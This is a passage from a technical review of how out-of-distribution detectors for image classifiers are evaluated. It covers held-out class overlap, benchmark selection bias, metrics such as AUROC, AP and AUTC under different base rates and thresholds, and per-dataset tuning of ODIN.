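| Classes held out of one dataset | The held-out class lies outside the known ones in the detector's representation |
| Classes graded by similarity to the known ones | The measure of similarity tracks how hard a class is to detect |
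| Images selected for being hard | Whatever fooled one network, or one group of people, is hard for other detectors too |
| Simple synthetic images | A detector that does well on photographs can still fail on trivial inputs |

Resizing effects and hidden known objects have already cast doubt on the first assumption. The others need separate evidence.

### When the held-out class overlaps the known ones

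Hold-out tests differ in how many classes they leave out. One test in the OpenOOD collection of Yang and colleagues trains a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits, treats the other four as unseen, and averages the results over five such splits. Ahmed and Courville hold out a single class at a time.

*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) examined the single-class version for detectors that get no class labels. Each detector was fitted to a mixture of nine classes and tested on whether it flagged the tenth. The paper used three standard scores: distance to the nearest normal examples, Isolation Forest (how easily random cuts through the data separate a point from the rest) and Local Outlier Factor (how sparse a point's surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours). It applied them to raw pixels and to the codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network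 that learns to compress images and rebuild them.

When nine classes count as normal and one is held out, the normal images vary widely. If the held-out class falls in a dense region of the normal data, the detector gives its images low anomaly scores, while unusual images from the nine normal classes get high ones. AUROC then drops below 0.5 because the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than normal images.

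Ascárate and colleagues propose an index that estimates this overlap without training a detector. For each image *i*, find its *k* nearest neighbours and compute the share that belong to a different class:

ℓ_k(i) = (number of the *k* neighbours with a different label) / *k*.

The index L_k is the average of ℓ_k(i) over all images. Suppose there are six pictures, each described by one number, and *k* is 2. If three boots have the values 1, 2 and 3 and three bags have 11, 12 and 13, every picture's two nearest neighbours share its class, so the index is 0. If three cats have the values 1, 3 and 5 and three dogs have 2, 4 and 6, the cat at 3 has a dog on either side, so its leakage is 1. The cat at 1 has one dog and one cat as its nearest neighbours, so its leakage is 1/2. The average over the six animals is 5/6, or about 0.83. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, an index of about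 0.9 would mean an image's position gives no information about its class.

The last three columns of the table show results averaged over the three scores. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage index | Held-out classes with AUROC below 0.5 | Held-out classes within 0.05 of chance | Direction instability |
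|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | VAE codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

Direction instability is one minus the share of held-out classes that score more than 0.05 above chance or the share that score more than 0.05 below it, whichever share is larger. If chance is 0.5 and five of ten classes score above 0.55, four below 0.45 and one in between, the instability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

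Ascárate and colleagues argue that reversing the score to fix an AUROC of 0.4 on one class would push the classes that were above 0.5 below it, and that nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will come next. A method could learn the right score direction for each class in the benchmark, but only by exploiting quirks of that dataset.

The index clearly separates Fashion-MNIST from the two photograph datasets, but it is less informative within those groups. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the VAE codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but far more reversals. With six rows from three datasets, the evidence supports using the index as a rough warning sign more than as a calibrated measure.

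Ascárate and colleagues call the test ill-posed when overlap is high, which is a fair objection to using it as evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies. But an AUROC of 0.4 is a valid and useful result for someone who needs to catch one particular class, because it means the detector will miss that class. Averaging across rounds is misleading, because AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 average 0.5, which is also the AUROC of a detector that gives every input the same score.

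These detectors used no labels. Anyone using the index for a classifier should compute it on that classifier's own features, with the held-out class included, because an unseen class can also overlap with a known one in those features. This happened with dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' work.

### Repeating the split

Because the result depends heavily on which classes are unseen, one fixed split is a weak basis for ranking detectors. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation to this problem. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into equal parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set.

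If a detector trains on sample outliers, splitting each outside class across folds puts pictures of that class in both training and test, so the test classes are no longer unseen. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues give every fold the same proportion of each ID class but keep each outside class within a single fold.

They add a rule for classes that form a hierarchy. If a network trains on cocker spaniels and labradors, huskies are harder to detect as unseen than birds, so the split should draw unseen classes from every branch of the hierarchy. The training folds should also cover every subclass of a known class. If the known class is "dog" and no Shih Tzu appears in training, the detector might flag a Shih Tzu in the test, and the benchmark would count this as a detector error even though a gap in the training data caused it.

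To check the procedure, they built a reference from 100 random splits with eight detectors and a vision transformer, then ran their cross-validation ten times. When the reference contained a significant difference between two detectors, cross-validation found it in an average of 9.2 of the ten runs using AUROC and 9.8 using the share of OOD images caught at a 5% false alarm rate. It also reported differences absent from the reference in 0.9 and 2.0 of the ten runs, respectively. The procedure can therefore replace the 100 repetitions with less compute, although a narrow win in a single run could still be false.

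Using more splits doesn't make the outside dataset a better choice, and the reference results include an example. The table shows the percentage of OOD images detected at a 5% false alarm rate, before and after the network trained on other classes from the same outside dataset.

| Known classes | Unseen classes | Energy, before | Energy, after | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
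| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 33.0 | 97.0 | 46.3 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 57.4 | 96.8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 41.2 | 29.1 |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | Rest of CIFAR-100 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 41.3 |

The test classes were absent from the outlier training in every row. Outlier training nearly solved the task when the outside images came from a different collection, but it did little when both sides came from the CIFAR collections. The likeliest explanation is that the network learned to recognise the other collection, since its classes share a source and a way of processing images. Cross-validation gives a reliable estimate of that ability, but a user who wants to detect new categories needs the figures in the last row. (The network had also pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the source of Tiny ImageNet.)

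### Grading categories by similarity

Some benchmarks control how closely the unseen classes resemble the known ones. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), by Vaze and colleagues, has an easy and a hard set for ImageNet, each with about 1,000 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, sorted by their distance from the known classes in the WordNet hierarchy. It also covers birds, cars and aircraft, where some species or models serve as known classes and others as unseen.

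*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) uses SSB to check whether conclusions from small tests hold at a larger scale. It compares ordinary training with outlier exposure and with ARPL+CS, a method from open-set recognition that pushes known classes away from a set of learned points. On small tests, outlier exposure was far ahead. With the MSP score and CIFAR-10 as the known data, it averaged an AUROC of 98.6% on six outside datasets, against 93.4% for ordinary training. On four tests that held out classes, it averaged 93.2%, against 88.9% for ordinary training.

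Most of that advantage disappeared on SSB. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the maximum logit as the score. Wang and colleagues used either scenes from Places or a large collection of web photographs for outlier exposure.

| Training | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Birds, hard | Cars, hard | Aircraft, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 79.9 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 77.7 |
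| Outlier exposure, scenes | 82.4 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Outlier exposure, web photographs | 79.4 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 66.6 |

Outlier exposure with scene images as the training outliers helped a little on ImageNet, but on birds, cars and aircraft it did worse than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that the outliers used for the small tests had network features similar to those of the test images. Suitable outliers are much harder to find for a large and varied set of known classes, and training on scenes does little to help a network detect an unfamiliar aircraft.

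They also recommend scores that respond to the size of the feature vector, such as the maximum logit and the energy score. The large tests of unseen classes don't support this. Across the ImageNet and bird sets, MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score all averaged 80.7%. The two recommended scores did better than MSP on tests that count altered pictures of known objects as OOD. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, for example, they reached 86.7% and 87.0%, against 80.5% for MSP.

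The link that Vaze and colleagues reported between accuracy and the detection of unseen classes also changed with scale. Wang and colleagues found the same link on small datasets but the reverse on large ones. They compared only four training methods at each scale, so the reversal could be due to which methods they happened to choose.

Similarity can also decide which classes count as unseen. Recalcati and colleagues used a network that classifies scenes from Places365 and took unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet. Benchmarks usually remove classes with the same name in both datasets and call everything else OOD. But if the network labels ImageNet's "alp" as "mountain" or its "mountain tent" as "campsite", most users would accept the answer.

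They built one group of tests using similarity in WordNet, with three cut-offs that count 56, 90 or 140 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as known. For another version, they judged the classes by hand and counted 356 as known, including objects that typically appear in a known scene. WordNet tends to miss that relationship because it groups things by kind, which puts "bed" and "bedroom" far apart. The hand-labelled version also includes images from SUN397, a second collection of scenes. The table gives AUROC in percent. OODL is a detector that fits a boundary around the features from one of the network's earlier layers.

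| Unseen images | MSP | ODIN | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.8 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet, same-named classes removed | 64.4 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, 140 classes counted as known by WordNet | 62.3 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet and SUN397, labelled by hand | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.9 | 67.5 |

OODL fell from first to last in the hand-labelled test, while the other three methods kept their relative order. Moving the WordNet cut-off didn't change the ranking. Careful labels may therefore matter more than the exact cut-off, but the hand-labelled test also added a new image source, so the labels may not be the only cause of OODL's drop.

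Hand labels can introduce their own bias. The scene network classified most dogs as "veterinarian's office" and towers, lighthouses and telescopes as "bank vault", probably because of their round shape. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of their labels agree with such mistakes, which would reward confidence-based scores like MSP and the maximum logit for accepting the wrong images. They tested only one network and one set of known classes, so a different classifier might produce a different ranking.

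### Selecting whatever fools a network

ImageNet-O selects difficult images more directly. It contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class, so that network's MSP score performs poorly on them by design.

Suppose two detectors each wrongly accept 20% of a large pool of candidate images, and half of the images that fool the first also fool the second. If a benchmark keeps only the images that fooled the first detector, the first has an error rate of 100% and the second 50%, although they did equally well on the whole pool. The benchmark is therefore biased against the network used to select the images, and also against networks and scores that make similar mistakes.

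Images chosen because one network got them wrong may also be easier for a different network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 post-hoc detectors on each of the main ImageNet benchmarks. The best detector had an FPR@95 of 18.0% on ImageNet-O, which was filtered this way, and 16.9% on NINCO, which was not.

### Mislabelled images from inside ImageNet

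Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for hard images in ImageNet-1K's validation set. A separate project, ReImageNet, had recently relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Its annotators had marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed all 2,597 because an image without a label doesn't necessarily show an unseen category.

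For each image, the annotators had five sources of evidence:

- an open-ended description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model;
- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the image;
- the known classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label.

One image labeled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. Before accepting the image as OOD, an annotator had to compare the fish with similar known classes and give it a specific name.

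Two annotators independently marked each image as OOD, as showing a known object, or as ambiguous. The team accepted every label on which the two agreed. A third annotator then joined them to discuss the disputed images, and the three marked any image they could not agree on as ambiguous.

Of the 2,597 images, 655 (25.2%) were OOD, 962 (37.0%) turned out to show a known class, and 980 (37.7%) were ambiguous. Even in the group marked "no ImageNet-1k class", 197 of the 474 images contained a known object. The 655 OOD images cover 522 categories, and 358 of the images show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed or another species of the same genus.

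A detector can't get a high score on these images by recognizing that they come from a different source, because they were collected the same way as the known ones. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have clean labels, but both take their images from other sources.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image classifiers with the 21 detectors. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. It came from DINOv3-7B, a very large network pretrained without labels, with a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance that rescales features to equal length. The best result for a ResNet-50 was 80.2%. For EVA02-L, the best detector reached 65.0%, 3.8 times its figure on NINCO.

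According to the abstract, no combination of classifier and detector gets an FPR@95 below 51%. That figure is lower than 64.4% because it comes from SigLIP 2, an image-text model like CLIP, while 64.4% is the best result for networks trained or adapted on ImageNet's labelled images. SigLIP 2 reached 51.2% only when it also received a long list of names for things outside ImageNet. Without the list, its best result was 71.8%.

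With such a list, the score is the share of the image's total similarity that goes to known names:

s(x) = (sum over known names) / (sum over known names + sum over outside names).

Each term is *e* raised to the image-text similarity divided by 0.01, so small differences in similarity can change the score a lot. Suppose the fish picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray" and the other known names contribute almost nothing. If the only outside name is "courtroom", with a similarity of 0.15, the score is above 0.9999 and the detector accepts the picture. If the list also contains "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.27, the score falls to 1 / (1 + *e*²), or 0.12.

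This explains why the choice of outside names mattered so much. WordNet names chosen to be far from every known class lowered SigLIP 2's FPR@95 only to 68.9%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which lowered it to 51.3%. Using both sets of names gave 51.2%. With the 522 correct names of the benchmark's own categories, it fell to 6.0%. A detector in real use can't have those names, but the result shows that SigLIP 2 represents most of these images well enough to tell them apart.

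The benchmark has its own selection bias. ImageNet's human checkers once accepted every image in it as an example of a known class, so the set consists of categories that people confuse with known ones. It is probably more useful for testing a classifier that will encounter lookalike species than one that will mostly receive unrelated objects.

ImageNet's training images went through a similar process, so some of them probably have the same kind of wrong label. If a few Denison barbs are among the training pictures of electric rays, the network has learned to accept them, and the test counts accepting them as an error. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results don't separate this effect from real difficulty. Searching the training images for the 522 categories would help settle the question.

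The set also has only 655 images, so an FPR@95 near 64% has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 655), or about 1.9 points, and a 95% margin of about ±3.7 points. That is precise enough to show that the benchmark is harder than NINCO, but not to rank DINOv3-7B (64.4%) above EVA02-L (65.0%). With barely more than one image per category, the set can't show which categories a detector misses.

NINCO has 64 categories with about 90 images in each, so researchers can measure how well a detector handles each category. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders as known, 84% of donuts and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese, often mistaking them for barn spiders, bagels and carbonara. For this transformer, the maximum logit beat MSP on average, but its advantage came from the easier categories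 and it did no better on the hardest ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish results for every category, so that readers can judge by the categories that matter to them.

### Easy images as a minimum check

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on their code. Each set has 400 images in sizes and file formats typical of ImageNet. Any sensible detector should reject these images, which include plain black, white and grey ones. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in that set.

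The table gives the percentage of images wrongly accepted in three of the tests.

| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Cosine similarity to category averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

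ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. The relative Mahalanobis distance ranked at or near the top on NINCO's photographs for most of those networks. The cosine score failed several unit tests on only seven networks and still beat MSP fairly consistently on NINCO, so a detector can do reasonably well on both the unit tests and the photographs.

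A camera can produce black or white frames when it fails or something covers the lens. A one-line rule that rejects any image whose pixels are all identical could catch them. But failing on these frames suggests that the score behaves strangely far from ordinary photographs, and the same weakness could affect inputs for which nobody has written a rule. The pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image but only 2.8% of images in a separate test with plain colours, so a detector that passes one simple test can fail a similar one.

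Bitterwolf and colleagues keep these tests out of the average and report the number of failures separately. Suppose a detector has a mean FPR@95 of 30% over NINCO's 64 categories. If black images, like those from a dead camera, were added as a 65th category and the detector accepted all of them, the mean would rise only to 31.1%, and a reader would not notice the failure from the average.

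## Error measures, rare anomalies and tuning

A benchmark with clean images and well-chosen unseen categories can still produce a score that doesn't reflect performance in deployment. The score may be calculated with a far higher proportion of anomalies than the system will meet, or the researcher may have used the test data to choose the threshold or the detector's settings.

### One detector at three base rates

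Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 83% of OOD inputs, which gives it an FPR@95 of 17%. The person who receives its alarms wants to know how many of them are real. That depends on the base rate, the share of inputs in deployment that are anomalous. If π is the base rate, *r* the share of anomalies that the detector flags and *f* the share of ID inputs that it flags, then the precision, or share of flags that are correct, is

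precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

With *r* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.05, a stream of 100,000 inputs gives these results.

| Base rate | Anomalies flagged | ID inputs flagged | Precision | Anomalies among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 41,500 | 2,500 | 94% | 15% |
| One in ten | 8,300 | 4,500 | 65% | 1.9% |
| One in a thousand | 83 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in all three rows because they depend only on the distribution of scores within each group, not on group size.

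If one input in a thousand is an anomaly, a detector that catches 83% of anomalies and flags 5% of ID inputs would give an expert about 60 false alarms to check for every real one. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to catch the same 83% while flagging only 0.083% of ID inputs. Its FPR@95 doesn't show whether it could. If half of the inputs are anomalies, nearly every alarm is real, but 15% of the inputs that the detector accepts are anomalies.

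Some error measures assume a fixed share of anomalies. Liang and colleagues reported a "detection error" for ODIN, which averages the share of ID images wrongly flagged and the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, so it assumes that half of all inputs are anomalies. On cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN cut this error from MSP's 19.9% to 4.7%. If one input in a thousand were an anomaly, MSP would be wrong on 5.03% of all inputs and ODIN on 5.00%, because nearly all the errors would come from the 5% of ID images that both flag. The overall error rate would hardly show the improvement, even though ODIN would still catch about 96 of every 100 anomalies and MSP 65.

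### Average precision and its limits

Ahmed and Courville preferred average precision (AP) to AUROC, which they considered too optimistic because it doesn't react when normal images far outnumber anomalies, as they do in all their tests. For rare anomalies, they thought precision more relevant than the false positive rate. The formula is

AP = Σ_k P_k (R_k − R_{k−1}),

where *k* runs over the thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient, P_k is the precision at threshold *k*, and R_k is the recall, the share of anomalies caught. They chose this step-by-step sum over joining the points of the curve with straight lines, which can give misleading areas.

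AP can be calculated from the ten scores in the earlier AUROC example. The five OOD images scored 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.92, and the two lowest ID scores were 0.55 and 0.80. If the detector flags images from the lowest score upwards, its precision when it reaches each OOD image is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7. Each OOD image adds a fifth to the recall, so AP is the average of these values, 0.85. The table shows the effect of adding more ID images with the same scores.

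| ID images | OOD images | Share of anomalies | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 5 | 9% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

This supports Ahmed and Courville's complaint, since AUROC doesn't reflect the extra false alarms. But an AP score only holds for the share of anomalies in the test set. In their ImageNet groups, that share runs from 8.3% for hounds to 16.7% for spiders and fungi, because the hound group has 12 categories and the other two have 6 each. MSP's AP was 23.9% on hounds and 21.2% on spiders, which is 2.9 times a random detector's AP for hounds but only 1.3 times for spiders.

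Neither share is related to how often a naturalist's website receives a new species. With the full list of scores, the website's owner can use the precision formula to calculate the AP for any base rate, but nobody can convert a published AP to a different base rate without those scores.

AP also fits poorly with Ahmed and Courville's own assumption that finding anomalies matters more than avoiding false alarms. Call the detector in the last row of the table A, and suppose that detector B gives its ten lowest scores to ID images and its next five to the five anomalies. B's precision at the successive anomalies is 1/11, 2/12, 3/13, 4/14 and 5/15, so its AP is 0.22, about half of A's. But B catches all five anomalies by flagging 15 images, while A has to flag 205. Someone who mainly wants to find the anomalies should choose B, which also has the higher AUROC, 0.98 against 0.84.

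Detector A gets nearly all of its AP from the two anomalies at the top of its list. This makes AP a good measure for a curator who checks a backlog starting with the most suspicious specimens and stops when new finds become rare. A hospital that must not miss a new disease would learn more from the number of false alarms it has to accept to catch nearly every case.

### When the known images are the class to find

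Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is almost the same as AP, and some treat the ID images as the class to be found. A mediocre detector can then score very high. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP with its usual softmax score on several OOD sets. The table gives the paper's results in percent. The last column, calculated from the dataset sizes, is the AUPR of a detector that guesses, assuming 50 validation images per known category.

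| Known categories | OOD dataset | AUROC | AUPR | AUPR of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 | NINCO | 73.6 | 95.9 | 89 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet-O | 79.5 | 98.9 | 96 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet-OOD | 78.3 | 85.4 | 61 |
| ImageNet, 100 | ImageNet-OOD | 90.3 | 70.2 | 14 |

Cutting the ID classes from 1,000 to 100 made the task easier, and AUROC rose by 12 points. But AUPR fell by 15 points, because the number of ID images dropped tenfold while the OOD images stayed the same.

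*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, computes AUPR once with each class as the positive one and reports the harmonic mean. This gives weight to both classes, but the result still depends on their shares. A detector that guesses at random scores 50% when half the images are OOD and 18% when a tenth are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses AUROC as its main measure and AUPR as a secondary one, partly because random guessing always gives an AUROC of 0.5.

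### Equal AUROC, different thresholds

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses one. On the original ten scores, detector A ranks the ID image above the OOD image in 21 of 25 pairs. Detector C gives the ID images 0.99, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 and the OOD images 0.95, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. It also ranks 21 of 25 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.84. If the owner needs to accept all five ID images, A also accepts three OOD images and C accepts one. If the owner is willing to reject one ID image, each detector accepts one OOD image.

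Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, add that even a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups. The gap between them may be so narrow that a slightly different threshold would cause many errors. They also object to choosing a new threshold for each outside dataset. A deployed system's inputs aren't labeled by dataset, so it needs a single threshold for all of them.

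To show the difference, they tested two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP trains a network to preserve distances between inputs and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They set each detector's threshold in two ways, once to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and once to make the two kinds of error equal on CIFAR-100, which served as the validation set. All figures are in percent. AUTC is their own measure, and lower is better.

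| Detector | OOD dataset | AUROC | AUTC | OOD images missed, threshold from CIFAR-10 | OOD images missed, threshold from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 33.6 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| ODIN | LSUN scenes | 97.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| ODIN | House numbers | 89.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 | 17.0 |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 97.4 | 26.4 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| SNGP | LSUN scenes | 99.1 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
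| SNGP | House numbers | 99.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

With the threshold from CIFAR-10, ODIN misses 4% of one kind of out-of-distribution image and 51% of another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each dataset to make the rates of missed and falsely flagged images equal. With ODIN, both rates were 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on house numbers. With the threshold from CIFAR-100, the detectors miss far fewer out-of-distribution images, but ODIN flags 19.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and SNGP flags 16.2%, instead of 5%.

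The same problem affects FPR@95 when OOD is the positive class, as it is for Zhang and colleagues. The threshold is then set to catch 95% of each OOD dataset, so it differs between datasets. This is a legitimate way to describe how well two sets of scores separate, but an operator couldn't set those thresholds in advance.

Drift can also come from the familiar inputs. A threshold set to accept 95% of them does so only as long as they resemble the images used to set it. When photographs of known categories were corrupted, MSP rejected more than half of the ones that the classifier still got right. *OOD-RL-Bench* took undisturbed runs of LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and labelled the later steps as anomalous, as if a disturbance had occurred. One detector got an AUROC of 0.81, so its scores must rise as a run goes on, and a fixed threshold would give more false alarms late in a run.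 When *OOD-RL-Bench* compared scores from the same moments in disturbed and undisturbed runs, the detector's overall AUROC was 0.54.

### Measures that include the threshold

AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, uses scores between 0 and 1 on which higher means more anomalous, the reverse of the scores so far. One curve shows the share of ID images that the detector flags at each threshold and the other the share of OOD images that it misses. AUTC is the average of the areas under them:

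AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2.

It is 0 for a detector that scores every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1, and 0.5 for a random one. It doesn't depend on how many images each group has or on which class counts as positive.

The formula turns out to be very simple. An ID image with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold below 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the area. AUFPR is therefore the average score of the ID images, and AUFNR is one minus the average score of the OOD images:

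AUTC = (1 + average ID score − average OOD score) / 2.

For ODIN on Tiny ImageNet, the averages are 0.452 and 0.780, which gives 0.336.

AUTC can rank detectors badly because it depends only on the average ID score and the average OOD score. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN, but at the threshold set on CIFAR-10 it misses more than three times as many OOD images. AUTC can also change when the detector's decisions stay the same. Suppose two ID images score 0.1 and 0.3 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.7, so that AUTC is 0.30. Squaring the scores and the threshold leaves every decision the same but raises AUTC to 0.34. Scores without fixed limits, such as the Mahalanobis distance, need rescaling before AUTC is computed, and a single extreme image could then squeeze the other scores into a narrow range.

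Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and weights both kinds of error equally. They recommend reporting it with error rates at a fixed threshold, and they leave open whether better separation makes detection more reliable in practice. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR@95.

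Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, study industrial inspection, where a detector has to find the defective pixels in photographs of products. AUROC does little to separate detectors on this task, since five recent ones all score between 98.6% and 99.3% on MVTec AD, a standard collection of such photographs. Zhang and Du start from AUKS, the area between the true positive rate and the false positive rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning as before, this area is the difference between the two average scores, or 1 − 2 × AUTC, so AUKS ranks detectors exactly as AUTC does.

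Their improvement is to count only thresholds that somebody might use:

Bounded AUKS = 1/(θ_U − θ_L) × ∫ (TPR(θ) − FPR(θ)) dθ, from θ_L to θ_U.

The lower limit θ_L is the median of the normal scores plus a multiple of their typical distance from that median. The upper limit θ_U is the score that normal examples should exceed with a small probability, which Zhang and Du set to 1%. They estimate θ_U by fitting a curve to the top tenth of the normal scores. Neither limit requires anomalies. F1-EV, an earlier measure, takes its upper limit from the threshold that works best on the test set, and finding that threshold requires labelled anomalies.

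Suppose the threshold limits are 0.30 and 0.50, and the false positive rate falls linearly from 6% to 1% between them, averaging 3.5%. Detector D scores every anomaly above 0.50, so its true positive rate is 1 throughout and its Bounded AUKS is 1 − 0.035 = 0.965. Detector E's anomaly scores are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.50, so its true positive rate averages 0.5 and its Bounded AUKS is 0.5 − 0.035 = 0.465. The difference in AUROC looks small, with at least 0.99 for D and 0.965 for E. But at a threshold of 0.45, D catches every anomaly and E catches a quarter of them.

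The upper limit implies a base rate of anomalies. Every threshold in the range flags at least about 1% of normal examples. If one input in a thousand is an anomaly, even a detector that caught every anomaly would have a precision of at most about 9%, so the thresholds such an application needs lie outside the range. This matters less for the measure's original purpose, because defective pixels aren't that rare in a damaged product.

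### Tuning on the outsiders

ODIN has two settings, a temperature *T* and the size ε of the pixel shift. With *f*_i as the logit of category *i*, it computes

S_i(x; T) = exp(*f*_i / T) / Σ_j exp(*f*_j / T)

and replaces the image *x* with x − ε sign(−∇ log S), where S is the largest of these probabilities. Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε, or 210 combinations. For each outside dataset, they kept the combination with the lowest FPR@95 on 1,000 of its images, then tested on the rest.

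*Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this gives a separate value of ε for each outside dataset. To use these values, a deployed system would have to know which dataset an image came from before deciding whether the image was an outsider, but the detector is needed because that information is unavailable. The invented error rates below show how using separate values affects the reported average.

| Setting | FPR@95, outside dataset 1 | FPR@95, outside dataset 2 | Average |
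|---|---|---|---|
| Low ε | 4% | 40% | 22% |
| Medium ε | 15% | 18% | 16.5% |
| High ε | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Best for each dataset | 4% | 10% | 7% |

No single detector in this example gets below 16.5%, but a paper that tuned per dataset would report 7%.

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) also tuned ODIN, choosing its settings from a smaller grid by their error on a validation set. Ahmed and Courville criticise that paper too for tuning separately on each anomaly dataset. *Generalized ODIN* changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD data.

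Liang and colleagues answered this objection by saying that the choice of outside images used for tuning seemed not to matter, in which case one setting should work about equally well everywhere. Ahmed and Courville's results give this some support. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.00005 throughout, ODIN beat MSP in 15 of the 20 hold-out rounds on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, though by less than two points on average. Even these settings weren't entirely free of outside data, since Ahmed and Courville took them from common practice.

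ODIN does much worse in later tests on standard suites. Liang and colleagues originally reported an FPR@95 of 7.5% for ODIN and 40.8% for MSP on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. Liang, Hou and colleagues, following the OpenOOD protocol with a different network, got 75.3% for ODIN and 43.3% for MSP. MSP has no settings to tune and its result barely changed, so the cause of ODIN's original lead was specific to ODIN. It might have been the tuning, but it could equally have been the resizing method, because changing that alone had more than tripled ODIN's error rate in the SC-OOD experiments. Separating the two would require changing only the tuning while keeping the same network and images, and neither comparison does that.

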